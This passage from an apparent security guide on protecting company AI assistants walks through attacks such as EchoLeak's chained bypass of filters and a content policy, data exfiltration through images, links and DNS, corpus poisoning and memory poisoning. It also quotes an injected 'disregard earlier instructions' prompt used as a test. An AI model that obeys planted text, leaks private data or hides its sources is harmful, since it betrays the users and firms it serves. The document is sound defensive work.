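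The rule covers everything in the context, not only the passages the answer appears to use, because developers cannot reliably tell which passages influenced the model. For example, an answer that mentions no salaries may still depend on one. A passage that contributed nothing can therefore restrict where the answer may be sent, which gives developers a good reason to retrieve less.

Applied literally, the rule would prevent some of the assistant's ordinary work. The user's question is also in the context, and the firm's map lists only the user as its reader. The intersection therefore never includes anyone else, so the assistant could not email other people. A sensible exception is that naming a recipient releases the user's own question to that person. The user cannot release the salary file this way, because only its owner may add readers.

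Customers are a harder case because the assistant cannot quote the returns page to them while the page is restricted to staff. The firm can mark the page as public, or require a support agent to approve each message after seeing its full text and destination. In either case, a person makes the decision and ordinary code enforces it. The model should not be able to authorise a disclosure, because planted text can cause it to do so. Some architectures calculate these reader lists automatically, but a team can write the objective before choosing an architecture.

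### Closing the outbound channels

The objective helps only if the team has found every route output can take to leave. The firm's map already includes images, links and emails, and new features tend to add more.

| Channel | How data leaves | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Image on the answer page | The browser requests the image's address as soon as the page appears | Load images only from the firm's own server, and only ones that the firm stored there |
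| Link on the answer page | The browser sends the address when the user clicks | Show no links, or only addresses copied exactly from a retrieved document |
| Tool call | The service receives whatever the model put in the request | Compare every recipient with the permitted readers before the call runs |
| Created calendar event | Guests, and anyone who can view the calendar, read the title and description | Make the event private and allow only permitted readers as guests |
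| DNS lookup | The name that a program looks up reaches the owner of the domain | Disable lookups where the assistant runs code, or allow only a fixed list of names |
| Web search | The search company receives the query, and a site receives the address when the assistant opens a result | Write the query before private passages enter the context, and open only addresses that the search returned |

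Links are the most awkward exfiltration channel to close because users want them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a phishing email make the assistant collect sensitive information from the user's inbox and hide it in a clickable link using invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its Q for Business assistant by not rendering links at all, which is safe but makes it harder for employees to check an answer against its source.

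Allowing only web addresses copied exactly from retrieved documents is a reasonable compromise, because the model cannot add confidential data, such as a salary, to them. An attacker could still supply several addresses and have the model choose among them based on that data, which would reveal a little information. The risk is small with links, which someone has to click, but larger with images, since dozens can load without a click.

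The domain name system (DNS) is easy to overlook as a way to leak data because a program uses it before connecting to a server. The program looks up the server's numerical address, and its query can reach a name server that the domain's owner runs. If the program puts data in the name it looks up, the owner can receive that data even when a firewall blocks every later connection.

Actions can also carry information in values that look harmless. A refund of up to €200, set to the cent, can be any of 20,000 amounts, which is enough to convey a four-digit PIN to the customer who receives it. The firm may decide to accept such a narrow channel, but it should do so knowingly. The payment's free-text reference can carry much more information, but the firm could prevent this by filling it with the order number.

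### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how an attacker can defeat several of these controls in succession. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public material and matches each step with the safeguard it defeated. The attacker needed only to email an employee whose company used Copilot.

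1. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an assistant, and the classifier let it through.

2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and the search retrieved the email. To make this likely, the researchers wrote one long email with many sections, each introduced as a guide to a common office topic. If the search divided the email into passages, those passages would lie close to many possible questions. Copilot then placed the outsider's text in the same context as internal files, and no control separated the two.

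3. The email told the model to choose the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the filter recognised only one of several ways to write a link in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting. A link in another form survived. At this point the attacker still needed the employee to click.

4. The researchers replaced the link with an image, which needs no click. The same gap in the filter let it through. This time the page's content security policy, a list of servers from which the browser may load images, blocked the attacker's server.

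5. The list included many of Microsoft's own services. One of them, part of Teams, would fetch any address that a request contained. The image therefore pointed to Teams, with the attacker's address inside. The browser made a permitted request, and Microsoft's server delivered the data.

6. The email also asked its reader never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

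Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published its record on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. GCVE (2025), a database that republishes the official record, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none". It also shows that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component, which seems the better reading for a flaw that lets an email expose a company's files.

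Ravia adds that, as far as his team knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. A company that uses a supplier's assistant may be unable to close an outbound channel itself, so it needs to ask the supplier about each channel before buying.

Reddy and Gujral also list defences in a table and mark which would have stopped each step, but they base these judgements on reasoning, not experiments. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if the assistant never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, yet in the table they mark a default that allows only internal sources as failing to stop the leak. The text is right about the attack as Ravia describes it, since the instructions would never have reached the model. But the firm's support agents need answers that combine customers' mail with internal policy, so the firm cannot adopt this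 defence everywhere.

The table also marks an approved list of web addresses as effective, but such a list failed at the Teams step. The list should name only servers that will not forward a request elsewhere. Permission-filtered retrieval would not have helped, because Copilot read only what the employee could read. Ravia calls the failure an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The intersection rule forbids the image request, however the model wrote the address, because the owner of the receiving server was not entitled to read the files.

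### Disclosures in 2026

Microsoft fixed this route, but the Aim Labs team, now Cato AI Labs, later found others in Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three new attack chains that steal data without a click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. It also reports that Copilot's sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs code, had a documented block on outbound traffic, which failed. Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

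Rubrik, a data-security company, had already found another way out of a Copilot sandbox. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* describes ChatMate, an attack that began with hidden instructions in a document the victim uploaded. Copilot's sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine underneath it did. After the attack escaped the sandbox, the attacker could send requests to the victim's Copilot and read the replies, while the victim saw a harmless answer about the document. Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026 and Microsoft fixed it in April. A team that records "no internet access" for a sandbox on its map should therefore also check the machine underneath.

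Varonis, another security company, disclosed two attacks that start with a user's click. *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes SearchLeak, which chained three bugs and put a user's inbox and stored files at risk. CoSnitch, disclosed in August, mainly concerned the consumer version, Copilot Personal. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot, il bug CoSnitch svelato dall'assistente stesso* explains that a crafted link could carry a prompt that ran as soon as a logged-in user opened it, and Copilot then sent data out by fetching a web address. The prompt could also leave instructions in Copilot's memory that survived a change of password. Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on 18 August. The attack shows a possible gap in the firm's own map, where the row for writers of the user's question names only staff. If a link can fill in and submit the question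 box, that row should also include anyone who can get an employee to click.

Atlassian's Rovo, an agent that works across the company's project-tracking and document products, failed in a more basic way. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows that text planted in an uploaded file could make Rovo add project tickets and documents to a web address and then open it. The attack worked even when an organisation had switched off web search, because that setting did not disable the tool for opening addresses. Rovo also displayed images from model output, which gave attackers a second channel. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May and published more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable. The firm should test each channel by trying to send data through it, because a setting's name is poor evidence of what it blocks.

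Cato AI knew of no real attack that used ReLeak, and Varonis found no misuse of CoSnitch. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which records a separately listed flaw from June, also lists exploitation as "No". These statements are reassuring about known incidents but are weaker evidence of how often such theft occurs. The EchoLeak email suppressed its own citation, and a Rovo user who reopened the chat saw normal output and no trace of the attack. Victims are unlikely to report something they cannot see, so the evidence would mostly be in the supplier's logs.

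### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) warns users in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that planted text can lead to exfiltration when an assistant has access to private data, is exposed to content that an attacker can write, and can communicate externally. Such an assistant can follow the attacker's instructions, find something worth stealing and send it out. This kind of theft cannot occur if any one of the three conditions is missing.

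A team can use the trifecta as a quick test. The firm's assistant fails it because it reads the file store, accepts mail from strangers, and can load images and send email. The team can also apply the test to each kind of question. A question about holiday allowance may need only the wiki. If the assistant leaves the mailbox out of that search, strangers cannot directly influence the answer, although the 300 wiki editors still can. A support question needs the mailbox and some internal files, so the firm must restrict outbound channels for that kind of question.

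Suppliers have also usually chosen to close the channel. Willison lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. Almost all the suppliers fixed the problem promptly. He is sceptical of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. His argument favours closing a channel completely over making injection less likely. EchoLeak supports this, provided the channel really is closed.

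An assistant can pass the test and still give dangerous answers. Even if the firm removes links, images, outgoing email and every other outbound channel, a stranger's message to the mailbox can still make the assistant tell someone in accounts that a supplier has new bank details. This attack requires neither external communication nor private data, because the attacker doesn't need to receive anything and the false statement can come entirely from the attacker's own text. The hidden text in the Connecticut court filings that Smith described was a similar attack, meant to change a reader's conclusion. The trifecta also doesn't apply to the warehouse worker and the salary file, because there the person asking is the one who should not have the answer.

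### Extracting a corpus through questions

Users can also learn too much by asking many questions, as in the extraction attacks that Xu and colleagues survey. With a working permission filter, the firm's employees can extract only what they could already open, so the remaining danger is that they copy it in bulk. A support agent about to join a competitor might want to copy a month of customer mail. If each answer reveals five new messages, copying 5,000 messages takes at least 1,000 questions. A limit of 100 questions a day would spread the copying over ten days and make it easy to notice.

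Extraction is a more serious threat when users are allowed to receive answers based on a document but not to read it. The manager in the earlier example, who may learn only whether a planned hire fits the budget, can ask whether the hire would fit at €64,000, then try a higher or lower figure depending on the answer. If the unspent budget is between zero and €128,000, he can find it to the nearest €1,000 with seven questions. If he also knows the total budget, he can subtract the unspent amount to get the sum of his colleagues' salaries. Every answer was permitted and none contained a salary, so a filter for confidential text would find nothing. The objective would have to limit what the answers reveal together, for example by allowing one such question per planned hire.

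Al Masoud and colleagues propose SD-RAG for a simpler version of this problem, in which the user tries to make the model reveal restricted details directly. The document owner writes restrictions in plain language, such as "hide the names of patients". After the search, a language model redacts the retrieved passages according to the restrictions that apply to them, without access to the user's question. A model then answers the question from the redacted text, using a separate prompt. The principle behind this design is also useful in other systems. If the output goes to someone untrusted, no single prompt should contain both unfiltered documents and unfiltered user input.

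Al Masoud and colleagues compared this with a baseline that puts the restrictions, the passages and the question into one prompt. They used invented articles and measured a privacy score, the share of relevant restrictions that an answer respects. To simulate an attack, they added an instruction to disregard earlier instructions and output the whole context.

| Method | Privacy score, honest user | Privacy score, injected question |
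|---|---|---|
| One prompt (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Redaction by rephrasing | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Redaction by removing details | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Al Masoud and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 58%", measured in percentage points. The score rose from 0.20 to 0.78, nearly quadrupling. With the stricter method, the completeness of answers to honest users fell from 0.69 to 0.60. The separation works, because an attacker who obtains the whole context gets only redacted text. The redaction is less reliable. Even with an honest user, the stricter method broke about one restriction in six, which would be unacceptable for a salary file.

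The scores also warrant caution. Al Masoud and colleagues used one handwritten attack and two models with seven and eight billion parameters, both small by current standards. They counted a restriction as broken when telltale words appeared in the answer, so a paraphrase that revealed the same fact could have been counted as safe. They also acknowledge that background knowledge can defeat redaction. If a user asks what minor offence John Doe committed and the system replies that "a man" failed to pay for parking, the user can infer that the man is John Doe.

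Al Masoud and colleagues assume that users may be malicious but that the corpus can be trusted. They consider this realistic for a small organisation in which only trusted members can add documents, and it may be. The assumption doesn't hold for the firm, because strangers can add to its corpus by writing to the support mailbox. They admit that a malicious passage could disable the redaction, because the redacting model has to read the passage and may follow its instructions. A stranger's email could therefore include an instruction to leave the salaries in.

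The firm could redact each document separately, so that text in the email would not affect how the salary file is redacted. The answering model would still receive the email alongside whatever remained of the salary file, and could still put that remaining text in an image address. SD-RAG doesn't check where an answer goes, because its threat model assumes that only the user who receives the answer might misuse it. The firm would need to add that check itself and keep strangers' mail out of any context that contains the salary file.

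## Protecting the integrity of answers

Even if an assistant never leaks a document, it can still give an employee an answer that an attacker chose, such as the attacker's account number in place of a supplier's.

### Telling an attack from a mistake

Language models also give wrong account numbers when nobody is attacking them, because they misread tables, confuse two suppliers with similar names, or invent a figure. The fraudulent number is a failure of answer integrity because someone with no authority over the supplier's records determined what the answer said. This difference in cause affects the remedy, since a more accurate model will misread fewer tables but will still copy the thief's number.

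A team can test whether planted text caused a wrong answer by removing that text. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, save the passages retrieved for each answer, delete the planted ones, keep the rest in the same order and ask the question again. If the attacker's answer disappears, it depended on the planted text. They also ask the question with a clean corpus to check whether the model makes the same mistake without the planted text.

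Deleting a passage shows whether it influenced the answer, but not whether its author was entitled to influence it. That depends on the subject. A customer's email should determine the answer when a support agent asks what the customer complained about, but not when the agent asks how long the refund period is. The owner of the returns page has authority over refunds, and the finance team has authority over bank details. If the owner of the returns page mistypes the refund period, the assistant's answer will be wrong, but this is not an integrity failure.

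An attacker can interfere with an answer in several ways:

| Form | Example at the firm | Why an employee may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen false answer | The assistant gives a thief's account number as the supplier's | The number looks like any other |
| Slanted recommendation | It ranks a product first because the vendor's brochure steered it | Every sentence may be true |
| Omission | It leaves a recall notice out of a product summary | Nothing marks the gap |
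| False citation | It credits the returns page with a rule from a stranger's email | The cited page exists |
| Malicious link | It sends the employee to a fake login page | The link appears in the firm's own tool |
| Blocked answer | It declines questions about a supplier's safety record | It looks like caution or missing data |

False citations do extra damage because employees use citations to check the rest of the answer. The firm can require the assistant to include a word-for-word quotation with each citation, and ordinary code can check that the quotation appears on the cited page. This would expose a rule that the page doesn't contain, but it wouldn't help if the assistant accurately quoted a page that the attacker wrote.

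Most experiments measure only whether the model gives a false answer chosen by the attacker, because software can search for a particular name or number. Even these searches can count failed attacks as successes. In a test of one defence, Dahal and Xiong read 20 answers that a text search had counted as new successes for the attacker. In 14 of them, the model had mentioned the attacker's claim only to question or reject it.

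### Instructions and false claims

An attacker can plant an instruction or a false claim in a document that the assistant retrieves. For example, an instruction might tell the model how to answer questions about refunds, while a false claim might state that the firm refunds purchases for ninety days when the real period is thirty. The instruction works only if the model obeys text in a retrieved passage, and training can make that less common. But a model that ignores every instruction in its sources can still report the ninety-day period, because the developer has asked it to answer from the retrieved passages. To be safe from false claims, it would have to disregard all the claims in its sources, which would defeat the purpose of retrieving them.

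Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, showed how much an attacker could achieve with claims alone. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer, and can add texts to the corpus but cannot read the corpus or query the model. Each planted text has to meet two conditions: the search must return it for the chosen question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues met them separately, by joining two pieces of text:

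$$P = S \oplus I.$$

The first piece, $S$, is meant to get the text retrieved. In the simpler version of the attack, $S$ is the question itself, since no other text is more similar to the question. The second piece, $I$, is meant to make the model give the false answer. GPT-4 wrote $I$ in about 30 words, and the researchers' program checked that a model reading it would give that answer. For example, to make an assistant name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, the text claimed that he had moved there from Apple.

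They tested this on Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions with a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions, and the search returned five passages per question. PaLM 2, a Google model, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. GPT-4's rate was also 97% by automatic text matching, but 92% when people read its answers.

Zou and colleagues also planted instructions in place of claims, including the question so that the search could find them, and these succeeded on 62% of the questions. The result shows that an attacker can leave instructions out without lowering the success rate, and a filter that looks for instructions will then find none. The lower rate for instructions doesn't show that models are more easily misled by claims, because the search also returned fewer of the planted instructions.

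The model read only the five passages that the search returned, so five planted texts among 2.7 million were enough to make up nearly all of what it read. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five passages, more genuine ones were included and the success rate fell. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the passages retrieved. The 97% figure therefore applies when the attacker has supplied almost all the evidence. This could still happen at the firm, for example if an employee asks about a new supplier and the search finds only the supplier's own emails.

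### Newer models and fuller corpora

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested what happens when honest evidence is plentiful. They ran 13 attacks on ordinary question sets, then on expanded versions with many more texts that give the correct answer. These are four of their results for Natural Questions:

| Attack | Success, ordinary corpus | Success, expanded corpus |
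|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, simpler version | 62% | 11% |
| CorruptRAG-AS, a template that calls the correct answer outdated | 89% | 14% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, the same claim in fluent prose | 88% | 50% |
| Jamming, a planted instruction that makes the assistant refuse | 85% | 3% |

Much of the protection came from the search, which returned far fewer planted texts when many legitimate ones were also available. The fluent version of CorruptRAG held up best, partly because the search still returned its texts fairly often.

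Storing a company's refund policy in many places would help against an outside attacker, but the copies would soon become inconsistent. When the policy changed, someone would have to find and correct every copy, and any they missed would become false evidence even without an attack.

The wording of a planted claim also affects how often an attack succeeds. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) gave GPT-5-mini 921 factual questions and planted one text for each, with ten passages retrieved per question. Without an attack, the assistant answered 92% correctly. Korn then compared a plain false statement with the fluent version of CorruptRAG, which warns the reader that many sources are out of date. The search found the plain statement for only about 61.5% of questions. When it did, the assistant adopted the false answer on 49.3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The search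 found the crafted text almost every time, and the attack succeeded on 81.9% of the questions the assistant had previously answered correctly.

Guo and colleagues trained a version of the same model to resist planted instructions. There is little reason to expect that training to stop the CorruptRAG text, because the text gives the model a false fact and a plausible reason to distrust the other nine passages, rather than an instruction.

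Korn found that other designs using the same model did better. When the assistant could search repeatedly and look for corroboration, the crafted text succeeded on 43.8% of questions. A system that wrote programs to compare about 2,600 passages reduced this to 24.4%. Korn could not tell whether the comparison helped or whether one planted text had less influence among so many genuine ones.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) compared models from several companies by putting two planted documents into the context with five legitimate ones. An attack counted as successful if the model passed on harmful technical advice, such as how to switch off a login check. GPT-5.3 did so in 7 of 15 cases (46.7%) and Llama 4 in 14 of 15 (93.3%). These results are good evidence that recent models remain vulnerable, but 15 cases per model are too few to be a reliable basis for choosing between suppliers.

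Changes to the search can make it harder to fool, but attackers can adapt to them. Thornton found that an attack tuned to a vector search got both its documents retrieved in 38% of 50 attempts. None succeeded when the search also scored passages by the keywords they shared with the question. When he tuned the attack to both methods, it succeeded in 20–44% of attempts. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) similarly found that existing attacks did much worse when the system split documents into passages and then ranked them a second time. This is probably in part because a split can separate the text that attracts the search from the text that contains the lie. An attack redesigned for such systems did substantially better. A team should therefore not assume that a system that resists old attacks will also resist an attacker who knows how its search works.

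A large corpus does not give much protection by itself. *ADMIT* (2025) reports an average success rate of 86% against automated fact-checkers that retrieve evidence, with about one planted passage per million. The attacker needs only a large share of the passages retrieved for one question, and a question about a minor supplier may have very few legitimate ones.

Most of these experiments also use public facts, which a model may have learned in training. Korn acknowledges that this complicates his results. A model that learned who runs OpenAI could use that knowledge to reject a passage that names Tim Cook. Its training data did not include the firm's refund policy or its suppliers' account numbers, so it can answer questions about those only from the retrieved passages.

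### Commands that silence other sources

A planted document can also combine a false claim with a command. Xu and colleagues describe ConfusedPilot as an attack of this kind on company assistants, in which planted documents carry "enterprise instructions" that take effect after retrieval. At the firm, a wiki editor could add a page of false sales figures with a command to rely on no other page. The command would keep the assistant from using pages that contradict the false figures. Training the model to ignore such commands would let it consider the correct figures again, but the false ones would still be among the pages it reads.

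A planted document may prevent an assistant from answering. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that a single "blocker" document could reliably make an assistant refuse the questions it targeted. The jamming attack that Zhang and colleagues tested is of this kind, and it nearly always failed in the expanded corpus.

Some attackers try to block every question that contains a chosen word, such as a supplier's name. Zhang and colleagues tested three methods for this on the ordinary Natural Questions corpus, with success rates of 99%, 35% and 0%. The 99% result was for an attacker who knew both the contents of the corpus and how the search worked. An insider might know both, but a stranger who emails the mailbox would not.

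A blocked answer is also a small failure of availability, but an uptime monitor will report no fault because the service still answers everything else. The firm would have to count refusals by subject to notice that the assistant has stopped discussing one supplier.

If an assistant declines to answer whenever its sources disagree, anyone who can plant a contradiction can block an answer. That risk is worth accepting for bank details, because a delayed payment is better than one lost to a false account number. For instructions on handling a dangerous chemical, the delay itself could cause harm. The team should decide whether a refusal or a false answer is worse for each subject before it decides how cautious the assistant should be.

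### Recommendations planted in memory

Attackers who want to influence answers include ordinary companies looking for customers. In February 2026 Microsoft described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, in which a company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its web page. The button opens the reader's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction to memory, it may favour the company months later, when the reader has forgotten the button.

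Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies. All the prompts targeted memory. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts were written to store only a favourable note, while the most aggressive were written to store whole paragraphs of advertising. Ready-made tools for adding the buttons were freely available, and their makers promoted them as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

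The study counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants stored the notes or how many later recommendations changed. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The study is therefore strong evidence that businesses will try this openly and cheaply, but a team can't use it to estimate how much harm to expect. Links in email are also a poor guide to how common such text is on the public web, which matters when a team ranks its threats.

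Ranking instructions by source would do little against the button, because its prompt arrives in the question box and the model gives a marketing department's words the same priority as the user's. The firm can stop this by requiring employees to read any text that a link fills in and submit it themselves.

Microsoft also advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This is useful after an attack, but it relies on an employee noticing that one harmless-looking preference isn't hers. The firm could instead restrict what memory may contain. If code stores only choices from a fixed list, such as preferred language and answer length, memory can't hold a note about a supplier. The assistant would be somewhat less convenient, since it could no longer remember the details of a project.

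### Approving sources

Microsoft's report also points out that a trusted website may contain comments from strangers. An assistant that trusts the whole site may also trust the comments, so it needs a record of who wrote each piece of text. The indexing program can attach provenance (where the text came from, who wrote it and when) to every passage, as it does with the list of permitted readers.

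The record of a text's source must come from the system that stored the text, such as the wiki's login or the mail server, and never from the text itself. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes AuthChain, an attack that supports a false answer with made-up evidence and signs of authority. An attacker can label a planted email as a notice from the finance team, but the email can't change the wiki's record of who edited a page.

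With provenance in place, the firm can approve sources for particular subjects. For a question about bank details, the assistant would search only the finance team's supplier register. Only a few members of staff could then influence the answer, rather than anyone with an email account. Approval also works however persuasive the planted text is, because the model never reads it.

Protecting the corpus itself is a neglected approach. Xu and colleagues' survey includes 42 papers on planting content but only four defence papers that deal mainly with the corpus. Two of those four trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible. Many other defences look for something odd in the retrieved text, which works badly when the planted text is well written. Zou and colleagues tried to detect their own planted texts by measuring how unnatural the wording was, but could catch them only by also flagging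 a large share of legitimate texts. One detector that Dahal and Xiong tested stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks when one retrieved passage was planted. It stopped none when all five passages were planted, presumably because none then stood out from the others.

Approval takes work, since someone has to maintain the list and check changes to the approved pages. The firm could do this for the returns policy and a few other pages, but not for every page its 300 wiki editors change. Approving the whole wiki would achieve much less. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists enterprise wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports as routes by which an attacker can reach a private corpus. Provenance also identifies only the account that made an edit, so if an approved editor pastes in a false paragraph, it will be recorded under her name.

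### Letting each passage vote

Some questions need a wide range of sources, so the firm can't approve them all in advance. It can still limit how much each source affects the answer. RobustRAG, a defence that Xu and colleagues describe, keeps the retrieved passages apart and then combines the answers they support. In a simple version, the model reads each passage on its own and either gives an answer or gives none. Ordinary code then counts the answers and returns the most common one.

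Suppose an employee asks how long the refund period is, and the search returns ten passages. Seven support the true answer, thirty days, and three don't mention the period. An attacker then plants two texts that give the period as ninety days, and these replace one of the seven and one of the three in the search results. Because the model reads each passage separately, each planted text can affect only one vote. The vote is six to two, and the assistant correctly reports thirty days. If the model had read all ten passages together, one planted text that called the rest outdated might have been enough to change the answer, as in Korn's experiment.

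If the attacker gets five texts into the ten retrieved passages, the assistant reports ninety days, because five planted passages support that answer, four genuine ones support thirty days, and one contains no answer.

Planted texts do double damage here because the search returns a fixed number of passages. Each one adds a vote for the lie and may push out a vote for the truth. If $H$ honest passages support the truth before the attack, and $m$ planted passages get in, the worst case leaves $H-m$ votes against $m$. The truth is certain to win only if

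$$H - m > m, \quad\text{or}\quad H > 2m.$$

With $H = 7$, the vote withstands any three planted passages, but four could defeat it.

The vote therefore assumes that the attacker can't place many passages among the ten. A single long email divided into sections, like the one in the EchoLeak attack, might supply five. Code can use provenance to allow each author one vote, which would stop a wiki editor with one account but not a stranger who writes from five email addresses. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) tests strategies for an attacker who adapts to a defence, including planting documents that support one another.

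Voting also relies on most honest passages being correct, which may not be the case just after a change. If the firm shortened its refund period last week, the system could retrieve one new page and six old tickets that give the previous period, and the outdated answer would win the vote. Telling the model to prefer newer information would leave it open to the CorruptRAG attack, in which the planted text describes the correct answer as outdated. The firm needs to take dates from its own records and remove superseded passages before the vote.

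Voting also assumes that one passage is enough to answer the question. To decide whether a customer may return a coat, the assistant needs the policy from one document and the purchase date from another, and neither supports an answer alone. A planted passage that declares the return valid could then win with the only vote. Voting is unsuitable for summaries and recommendations because long answers rarely match closely enough to be counted as the same.

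Dahal and Xiong tested a vote adapted from RobustRAG, using a small model, Llama-3-8B, and five retrieved passages. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, a second model judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The vote reduced endorsements from 42 in 100 answers to 20. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, a text search found that the vote removed the attacker's answer from 15 responses and introduced it into 15 others. When all five passages were planted, most answers with a clear verdict endorsed the attacker's claim on both question sets, as the arithmetic of voting predicts.

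Another defence, TrustRAG, filters the passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them. With one planted passage, it did better than the vote, reducing endorsements from 42 to 7 on Natural Questions and from 35 to 11 on HotpotQA. The judging model gave no clear verdict on another ten HotpotQA answers, so the true figure there may be higher. A plain warning to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsements to 55 on Natural Questions and 61 on HotpotQA, which is a good reason to test even simple defences that seem harmless.

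RobustRAG's designers also calculated how often they could guarantee a correct answer, whatever a limited number of planted passages contained. The guarantee holds only if legitimate evidence outweighs planted evidence. Xu and colleagues report that it covered 69–71% of questions in the multiple-choice test RQA-MC, but only 31–38% in the open-ended version, RQA. The assistant may also answer many of the remaining questions correctly, but without a guarantee.

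Separating passages can also make ordinary answers worse. Korn tested MADAM-RAG, in which a separate model reads each passage and the models then debate, seeing one another's answers rather than simply voting. Even with no attack, it failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions, and its accuracy was 56.6%, against 92% for the ordinary assistant. It also used 259 of the study's 359 computing hours, partly because the models ran one after another. Korn rebuilt the system with a different model and warns that the original may work better. Still, any method of this kind needs about ten model calls where an ordinary assistant needs one, so the firm should save it for questions with short answers and several independent sources. According to Xu and colleagues, later methods look for the largest consistent group of passages or give more weight to credible sources. Weighting sources again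 requires provenance, because the system must identify who each passage came from.

### Making the objective precise

A security engineer might object that answer integrity is too vague to be an objective. Whether a contract reached an outsider is a question of fact, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a summary is fair. "The assistant gives trustworthy answers" would therefore be a bad objective, because a tester couldn't tell when the assistant had failed to meet it, and every ordinary model error would seem to violate it.

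The objection is right about that sentence, but a team can write narrower ones for questions it can name. At the firm, two of them might be:

- Nobody outside the finance team can determine the account number that the assistant gives for a supplier.
- Nobody except the owner of the returns page can determine the refund period or conditions that the assistant states.

Each sentence names a fact and the people who may decide it, so a tester can check whether the sentence holds without a theory of fairness. For example, she can plant a false account number in the mailbox, ask the assistant for the supplier's details and see which number appears.

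The sentence about account numbers is also easy to enforce. Ordinary code can copy the number from the supplier register into the answer and remove any other account number, so neither the model nor a planted email can change which number appears. An attacker might still get the assistant to add that the register is out of date and that the employee should telephone a certain number. The safest reply to this question is therefore the register entry alone, with no text from the model.

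Refunds are harder because the assistant has to apply the policy to a customer's case, and the customer's email may contain false claims about the policy. The firm can have the model write out the policy from the returns page before the email enters the context, and show that text to the agent separately. The model could still misread the page, but the email couldn't cause the error.

These objectives should cover the fact, however the question is worded. Zou and colleagues tried rephrasing each question before the search, in the hope that texts planted for the original wording would no longer match. The attack still succeeded 87% of the time, down from 97%. Employees will also ask about refunds in many ways, so code that applies the rule only to one exact question would miss most of their questions.

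Narrow objectives leave many questions uncovered. If an employee asks which of three suppliers to choose, there may be no single right answer, and Wang and colleagues showed how strongly a supplier's own text can steer the choice. The firm can still specify who may supply the evidence, for example by excluding brochures from comparisons or labelling every statement from a seller. It could also measure how far a planted brochure shifts the recommendations and decide whether that shift is acceptable. If it isn't, the assistant should list the suppliers' prices and terms and leave the recommendation to the employee.

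## Protecting connected systems

A false answer does damage only when somebody believes it, but if the assistant sends its output straight to a payment service, money can leave the firm before anyone reads that output. The firm's connected systems include the payment service, the mail service and the browser that displays the answer page. An attacker can misuse these systems by changing which tool the assistant calls, changing the values it passes to the right tool, or getting another program to run the assistant's output as code.

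### Tools, values and code

Suppose a support employee asks the assistant to summarise a customer's email, and text in the email makes the assistant issue a refund. The firm can prevent this by not connecting the payment tool when the request is for a summary. Summarising doesn't require that tool, and the model cannot call a tool that the application hasn't connected.

Injections that change the values entered into a tool are harder to stop, because the task does require the tool. The support agent may want to refund €40 for a late delivery, but the email could make the assistant enter €200 or another customer's order number. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* describes a test in which the security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent with dummy data and used a simple injection to make it set the price of a trip to $0.

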